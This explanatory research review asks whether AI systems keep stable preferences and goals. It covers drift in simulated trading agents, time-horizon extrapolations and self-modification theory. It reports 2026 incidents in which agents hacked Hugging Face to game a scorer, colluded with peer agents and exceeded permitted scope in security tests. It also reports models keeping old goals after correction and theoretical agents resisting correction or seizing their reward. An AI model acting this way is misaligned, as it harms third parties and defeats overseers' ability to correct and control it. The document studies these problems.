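Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smallest being Nano, with reasoning turned off and on. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and on average 59.5% of them passed. They also used a statistical test that ignored small dips to count the curves with a significant trend across the steps.

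| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant trend, reasoning off | Significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning affected the pass rate more than model size did. With reasoning, Nano passed more often than either of the larger models did without it, and Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model's values more coherent.

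Reasoning helped less in other model families. It raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5-Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. The pass rate can also rise simply because curves become flatter, since a completely flat curve never falls. A model that always answers "A" would choose the ladder's outcome exactly half the time at every step and get a perfect score. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend, so flatter curves may explain some of the improvement. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curve was notably flat.

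The failures are still hard to explain as misunderstandings of the ladders. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two steps from the same ladder, it preferred the better one 99% of the time, even with reasoning off. Its choices were inconsistent with that order only when it compared each step with something else.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) also varied an outcome by degrees. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also had a consequence, such as deletion or shutdown of the model, and the researchers varied its intensity from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 until the risk of deletion reached about 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 avoided 3 at any risk of deletion, but mostly ignored threats of shutdown or reduced computing power.

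Across 48 combinations of model and consequence, Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence in five and no trade-off in 26. Those figures probably understate the models' consistency. The researchers told the models to maximise their points, so a model that always chose 3 may have been following that instruction. They also counted coherence as meaningful only if a model's choices changed smoothly or switched cleanly. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as the threat of deletion grew, but they classed its trade-off as weak because the change was uneven.

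### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

Fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes are circular while about 40% of ladder curves fail, partly because the ladder test is much stricter. A curve has six places where it can fall. If each had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only 61% of curves would pass. A curve also fails if it falls from 90% to 85%, even though the model prefers the ladder's outcome at both steps and its preferences haven't become circular. Random sets of three from Mazeika and colleagues' list are also easier to keep in order because they usually contain very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are deliberately similar.

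The two studies also set different standards for a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues use the model's choices to estimate a separate average and variance for each outcome. They tested the function on held-out pairs, but the outcomes in those pairs had already appeared in other pairs. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to $10, the function can predict that it will prefer the kayak to $10. It can't predict anything about a kayak with a hole in it, because it has no estimate for that outcome. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who points out that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy. They think trust requires values that carry over to new cases.

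So larger models can be better at ranking a fixed list without being better at extending the ranking to variations on it. The studies also compared different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included models with half a billion parameters and models with 405 billion, while the ladder study mainly compared three sizes of one recent model to study scale.

Ajayi and colleagues' own results contain evidence of a looser kind of coherence. They fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The formula assumes that each step up the ladder changes the odds of the model choosing the ladder's outcome by the same factor. Given one trial in which the model chose that outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula assigned a higher probability of choosing it to the first trial 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers. The models therefore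 responded to improvements in broadly the right way but made mistakes about the exact order.

An agent that lasts a million years will mostly face new cases. If its values apply only roughly to those cases, it might make sensible choices most of the time and still undo some of its own work.

### From stated choices to behaviour

In most of these experiments, the model's answer had no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares a model's stated preferences (the principles it gives in response to general questions) with its revealed preferences (the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations). But those situations are also imaginary, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had each of 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one it chose.

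Wang and colleagues' results partly support those of Mazeika and colleagues. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67). For realistic office tasks, the link between capability and cycles became weak and statistically insignificant after the researchers removed models that strongly favoured one position on the page. Wang and colleagues count cycles caused by this position bias as real incoherence, whereas Mazeika and colleagues treat the bias as indifference and average it out. How coherent a model appears therefore depends partly on how researchers treat position bias.

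The models also had preferences that their training doesn't obviously explain. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same length of output. This difference was larger in more capable models, although developers train models to help with tedious work.

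The available answers also affect how consistent a model's preferences appear. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models could give a neutral answer to abstract questions about their values, their remaining answers matched their choices in concrete scenarios much better. When models could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match fell to around zero or below. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make it seem to have a preference where it has none.

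Even a stable preference may not motivate a model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models judged the two pieces without knowing which was which. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models also wrote no better when winning would save 1,000 lives than when there was no prize.

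The models could have done better, since they produced the winning piece 76.8% of the time when told directly to make a strong effort. Their work also got worse when the prize was something harmful, so they took some notice of it. They may not have believed the offers, or training may have taught them to put the same effort into any ordinary request. Either way, they didn't behave like agents that use every opportunity to bring about the outcomes they rank highest. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

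Stated preferences predict some behaviour. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models gave their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from direct questions to predict choices in the last round of economic games, where no later rounds could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with.

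A model's description of its own priorities may also be wrong. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They also asked the models for the probability of illness, then worked out which relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the decisions. For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 20%.

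The costs the researchers inferred explained between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked about the task in general explained between 24% and 58%. When the researchers put an explicit probability in the prompt, decisions became much more consistent, and GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 99% or more. But the inferred costs also changed, and the models became less willing to defer. A model could therefore act almost perfectly consistently on priorities that differed from those it had shown without the probability.

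## Do AI agents keep to one goal over long tasks?

In the experiments on preferences, models made one choice at a time. Keeping to a goal is harder, since an agent may have to do it through hundreds of choices. Current agents work for long enough that researchers can test this directly. Researchers mostly look for goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal its operator gave it as it works on a task.

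### How an agent holds on to a goal

The numbers inside a language model's network (its weights) normally stay fixed during a task, and only the text it reads changes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model reads its instructions and everything that has followed them, including its own earlier messages, tool results and anything other people have sent. The operator's goal is usually a few sentences near the start of this text.

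The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. On a long task, the software that runs the agent has to delete or summarise the older parts, or rely on the agent's notes. Summaries leave things out. If each one had a 99% chance of preserving a particular instruction, the instruction would have only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred summaries. An operator can protect the main goal by pasting the original wording into every new window. The agent's own conclusions, such as why it rejected a plan or what an ambiguous phrase meant, are harder to protect.

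Chance also affects the output, because the model gives each possible next token a probability and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs that start from the same text can therefore diverge within a sentence, and the difference can grow.

On a long project, one running copy of a model (an instance) may hand the work over to another. The new instance has the same network, but its only information about the work is what the previous instance wrote down. A handover can help if the old instance had become confused, because the new one starts afresh. It helps less if the new instance has to read the whole confused history.

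### Stock trading under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had AI agents manage investments in a simulated stock market. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock helped one goal and harmed the other. At every step, which represented three months, the agent read the latest prices and news and decided what to buy and sell.

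Some of the messages pushed the agent towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were doing better, or get an email from an investor worried about returns. No message contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The researchers compared what share of its budget each agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

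All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. The messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, so in some cases a disposition from training may have overridden the instructions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

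The agents did worse when they had to switch goals. In another experiment, they had to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, notice when they had reached a financial target, and then return to the emissions goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks that it should have sold.

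To test whether the agents had forgotten their instructions, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so the amount of text since the instructions doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The researchers then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. The more of these replies the agent had in its history, the more it drifted. The agents may therefore have been copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations that support this explanation were not statistically significant.

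### Inheriting another agent's drift

By March 2026, newer models had largely overcome the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulated market with clearer instructions and a different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

A drift score of 0 means all the agent's money is in the right stocks, and 1 means it is all in the wrong ones. An agent with $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The score depends only on current investments, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to 0.

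The agents had to maximise profits for 30 steps while receiving messages urging them to consider the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had the model continue the run for ten steps. The instructions still stated the original goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 steps, then kept pursuing it for ten more when it should have returned to profit. In a third test, a model continued its own record after the researchers had changed the goal in its instructions from profit to emissions.

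| Model | Continuing a record that had drifted | Back to zero drift in the harder version | Adopted the new goal when its instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Not consistently | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | Yes |
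| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually saw the right goal but pursued it poorly | Not consistently | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Not consistently | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Not consistently | No |

Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. In the harder version, most models recognised the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, so part of the earlier mistake remained.

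In the third test, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3 wrongly kept the old goal after their instructions had changed. Operators want an agent to ignore pressure but still accept correction, and a model can do one without the other. Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may be harder to correct, and that such an agent, if deceptive, could follow its own goal for longer.

The researchers repeated the experiments in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. Most newer models again resisted the pressure. When given a weaker agent's record, they also recovered much better than they had in the stock market experiments, and only Qwen3 still drifted notably under pressure. The researchers think the simpler task may explain this.

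Both studies offered the agent only two goals and used a prompt to set its goal. A goal acquired in training might be more stable, since it would be in the network and would not depend on the text the model reads. But a system that lasted for millions of years would constantly read records left by earlier instances. In Menon and colleagues' tests, some models that had kept to their goal well by themselves lost it after reading one bad record.

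### Running a business for longer

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in 2025, tests agents over a much longer period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery schedule, lost track of an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and the models rarely recovered. Menon and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

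Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the context window filled up, so better memory alone might not make agents reliable over long periods. However, the benchmark scores an agent by the money it makes, and an agent that misreads a delivery date may still be trying to make a profit.

### What the task time horizon measures

Agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's task time horizons reach 27 hours for the best public models and are doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

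AI agents' time horizon would have to double a little over 28 times to go from 27 hours to a million years. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about eight and a half years, so agents would get there in 2035 if that pace continued.

Measurement errors would hardly change this date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift the date by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

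The extrapolation is misleading because the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent keeps working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is one whose parts depend on each other, such as fixing a complex system in which every repair reveals a new problem.

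A goal can last a very long time without requiring any long tasks. An agent that guarded an archive for a million years might never have to do anything that would take a person more than an hour. A model with a one-hour time horizon might have the skill for each job, but that time horizon would not show whether the model would still be guarding the archive at the end.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty rises over much longer periods, and researchers can't find out by timing people on tasks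 that would take a million years.

### Failure rates over a year

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same kind of data to ask how quickly success becomes unlikely as tasks get longer. He found that a simple model fits fairly well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, and any failure ruins the whole task, its chance of success is

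2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. *T* then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, except that Ord counts it in the time a person would need and not in time on the clock. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A year contains about 325 periods of 27 hours, so an agent with a half-life of 27 hours would have a chance of 2⁻³²⁵, or about 1 in 10⁹⁸, of completing a task that would take a person a year of continuous work. Extending the trend across models from the same 27-hour figure gives a million-year horizon by 2035, whereas extending a single model's failure rate gives almost certain failure within a year.

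In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting Gus Hamilton's finding that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on. Hamilton used a curve in which the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*T*)*ᵏ*). A constant rate would mean *k* = 1, but *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better. With a shape that roughly matches the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives a chance of success of 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*).

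For an agent with a 27-hour time horizon, the three curves give these chances of success:

| Length of task in human time | Constant failure rate | Declining rate (*k* = 0.6) | Log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One week | 1.3% | 13% | 14% |
| One month | 1 in 140 million | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| One year | 1 in 10⁹⁸ | 1 in 4.6 billion | 0.3% |

The last two curves fit the existing data about equally well. They give nearly the same predictions for a week-long task, but their predictions for a year-long task differ by a factor of more than ten million. We therefore can't use present measurements to predict how an agent would do on a task that takes a year, let alone a million years.

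An agent can also fail a task without abandoning its goal. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had faced the same random risk of failure in every minute, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Much of the decline in success on longer tasks must therefore come from tasks that include something the model can't do, even if it keeps to the goal.

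The constant-rate calculation also assumes that failures are never repaired. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do far better, just as error correction can preserve stored data. Ord suggested that the people in METR's study might have held up better on long tasks because they were better at correcting earlier failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But an agent can correct a departure from its goal only if it still has the goal to compare its behaviour with. Several of the models that took over GPT-4o mini's investments failed to return to the goal even though they had the right instructions.

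### What agents pursued in the incidents of 2026

The tests above gave agents a goal and tempted them away from it. In the summer of 2026, agents caused real harm by pursuing goals too single-mindedly.

Many of the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in at Hugging Face were working on security challenges that, by mistake, were impossible to solve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

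OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the challenges by the intended route, and they strayed far from it. But they kept trying to get a passing score for days, through many setbacks, as a reward-seeking model would. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. This drop fits a goal that lasts as long as the test. It doesn't rule out a longer-lasting goal, since the investigators studied only a few days, and OpenAI has reported that agents went on compromising its own systems afterwards.

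Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already identified two faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A model could have either fault without pursuing a goal beyond its current task.

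### Many instances acting together

Instances of the same model don't always behave alike, even on the same test. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran a security challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each new instance independently had a 21% chance of doing so, a group of ten would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that did.

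About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents had found a way to exchange messages, so they were not acting independently. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 that had been doing so for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of these quickly joined it, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that knew the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The 90% figure excludes most of the agents in the test, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and the great majority never exchanged messages.

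The agents that worked together were considerably unified. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would seldom do. But many of them had little to lose, because they were running out of resources or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

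Nobody had given the group a common goal. Its members had similar problems with the same scorer, and most seem to have been instances of one model, although a second model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Copies can evidently come to work together without anyone designing them to, but in this case their cooperation depended on being in the same situation, which copies scattered among distant stars would not be.

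The messages also let the project continue after individual agents' runs had ended. Agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July joined work that others had begun on 8 July, and some sent information that reached the group after their own runs had ended. A long-lived system could preserve its goal in the same way, with each instance learning it from earlier ones. The July agents' messages, however, passed on a departure from their task, much as GPT-4o mini's record did in the simulated stock market.

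## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goal?

An agent that lasted for a million years would presumably rewrite its program many times, and any rewrite could change its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that the agent would avoid changing its goal, because it would judge any change by its present goal. Researchers have since stated this argument mathematically and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way.

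### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses the program, or the utility function, that it will use at the next step. It can choose to keep the one it has. Every step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the utilities of all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

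They consider three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if it would never change.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it foresees that a changed version of itself would act differently.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it expects to win six of its next ten games if it leaves itself alone. If it uses the bug, it will stop caring which moves it makes and lose all ten. Counting every game equally, the three agents value these options as follows:

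| Agent | Leaving itself alone | Using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Leaves itself alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can never do better, by its own reckoning, than to set its utility to the maximum. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between all changes to itself, so it may wreck its own program by accident. For a realistic agent, they prove that if it starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by the original utility function.

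The realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent which changes itself only for a definite improvement will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

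### What the theorem assumes

The realistic agent always finds the best action and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification itself, and its observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Nobody else can change it. Everitt and colleagues also let the agent make any change at any time, which makes their result stronger, since an agent with fewer ways to change itself has fewer chances to go wrong.

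The theorem covers the utility function but not the information that the function uses. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might hack the chess program to report wins that the agent hadn't earned. A reward-seeking model, like those that Højmark and colleagues looked for, could therefore keep its goal and still take control of its reward.

A realistic agent also preserves its designers' mistakes. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they designed its utility function to change as it learns what people value, it has a reason to stop that learning and keep its first guess. It may even remove a built-in habit of trying new things, because each experiment lowers its expected utility, and so keep false beliefs about the world.

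### Agents that are slightly imperfect

No physical agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep Everitt and colleagues' model but give the agent one of four flaws: it makes slightly poor choices, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discounts the future too heavily. They calculate how much of the achievable value the agent could lose in the worst case.

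Suppose an agent can earn a utility of 1 every year by working and 0 by idling, and discounts each year of delay by 1%. The best possible future is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. Three of the flaws can be expensive, but they don't get worse as the agent rewrites itself:

- If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 each year, it can lose 0.2 out of 100.
- If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.001 each year, the upper limit on the loss is about 18 out of 100.
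- If it ought to discount by only 0.1% a year, it can lose about 87% of the achievable value. It would rather have 69 good years followed by nothing than wait 69 years for good years that never end.

An agent with these flaws still makes the best choices according to what it believes and wants, so it has no reason to change its goal any further.

Even an agent with the right goal and beliefs may eventually stop pursuing its goal if it accepts plans slightly worse than the best one. Suppose it accepts any plan worth at most 0.1 less than the best, and considers rewriting itself to work for 688 years and then idle forever. Today, it values all the years it would waste at 100 × 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.099. This loss is less than 0.1, so the agent may accept the plan.

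In general, if the agent tolerates a loss of ε and multiplies value by γ for each step of delay, the value it can lose from step *t* onwards is

ε ÷ γ^(*t*−1),

up to everything it could have achieved. In the example, this is 0.1 in the first year, about 0.27 after 100 years, about 15 after 500 years, and all 100 after 688. If the agent could not rewrite itself and had to meet the same standard again every year, it would never fall more than 0.1 short.

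A small tolerance also lets the agent neglect unlikely situations. It could rewrite itself to become useless after an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, since the expected loss is again about 0.1. Over a million years, it would encounter many events this unlikely.

Heavier discounting makes the decay faster. If the agent discounted by one part in a million each year and still tolerated losing a thousandth of the achievable value, about 6.9 million years would pass before it could lose everything. An agent's planning horizon therefore affects how long its goal is safe, because the agent has little reason to protect the goal in years it hardly cares about.

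These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decay like this. An agent whose mistakes were random would seldom choose the most damaging rewrite it could tolerate. The figures also leave out correction by humans or by safeguards such as the tested copies described earlier. An agent that knew about its own flaws might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, though those flaws would also affect its reasoning about them.

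### Trusting a more intelligent successor

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can work out what each possible successor would do. But an agent that could predict everything its successor would do would be as intelligent as the successor. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, concludes that the agent must judge its successor in abstract terms.

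People can sometimes trust a system to pursue a goal without being able to predict what it will do. *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. A system that acts in the open world is much harder to judge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but not that an AI commander will run a whole war as they would wish.

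An agent might want mathematical proof before a decision as important as rewriting itself. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every action the successor will take, so it has to reason that the successor will act only on proofs, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

Mathematical logic rules out the second step if the agent and its successor use the same system of proof. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" for a statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove everything, including that 1 equals 2. So a consistent agent can't prove that its own system of proof is always reliable, and it can't prove this about a successor that uses the same system.

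Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. If each rewrite uses up one level, an agent that starts with a hundred levels can rewrite itself a hundred times before it must stop or lower its standards.

Critics object that people trust their future selves without proving anything. Fallenstein and Soares agree that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but study proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Ordinary confidence may also be too weak for an agent that lasts a very long time, because even a tiny chance of corrupting the goal at each rewrite adds up over a billion rewrites.

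Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid the Löbian obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They look for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent that has them doesn't want to change them in its later self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

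They prove that if such an agent chooses its whole plan at the start, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves rewriting itself. Every plan with a rewrite has a counterpart without one that looks the same from outside, and they assume the two do equally well. But this agent settles all its future choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust a successor it can't predict.

An agent that makes one choice at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green. It therefore presses red, even though pressing green both times would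 earn it more. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself, so Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems don't arise. The agent then trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They then try other assumptions, which require the agent to reason more realistically about its decisions.

Demski no longer expects much from the proof-based approach. In *seeking collaborators*, an appeal for help with this research, Demski is optimistic about better theorems but thinks they are a long way from being a useful guide to real systems. One open problem is what happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes.

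### When the goal's concepts stop making sense

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still lose track of what the function refers to. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. If an agent defines its goal in terms of one model and then adopts a better model, the goal may be undefined in the new one.

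Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms. The agent can easily apply this definition while its model of the world is made of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, it has to work out which patterns in the new model correspond to atoms before it can tell how much diamond there is.

People cope well with changes like this. For example, chemists who learned quantum physics could still recognise a diamond. Unfamiliar cases are harder. Suppose the old model treated all carbon atoms as identical, and the agent discovers that some are heavier than others. It could then count only diamonds made from the usual kind of atom, or those made from any kind. Both definitions might fit every diamond the agent had seen. Training left a similar ambiguity in the CoinRun agent, because reaching the coin and reaching the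 end of the level were the same thing until someone moved the coin.

The usual argument for goal preservation doesn't settle which definition the agent should adopt. The agent would judge each definition by its current utility function, but that function doesn't assign values to the distinctions in the new model. Two copies of the agent that made the discovery far apart could choose different definitions, and each could believe it had kept the original goal.

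Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because its utility functions score sequences of actions and observations, which keep their meaning when the agent learns new physics. The drawback of stating real goals this way is that, as Soares and Fallenstein note, an agent that cares only about its observations may take control of what it observes instead of changing the world as its designers wanted.

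### Changing a goal to win trust

Everitt and colleagues assume that the world doesn't react to changes in the agent's program or utility function, and Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects the result. Neither assumption holds if other agents can inspect an agent's goal before deciding how to treat it. Omohundro remarked that an agent might deliberately change its goal in that case, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

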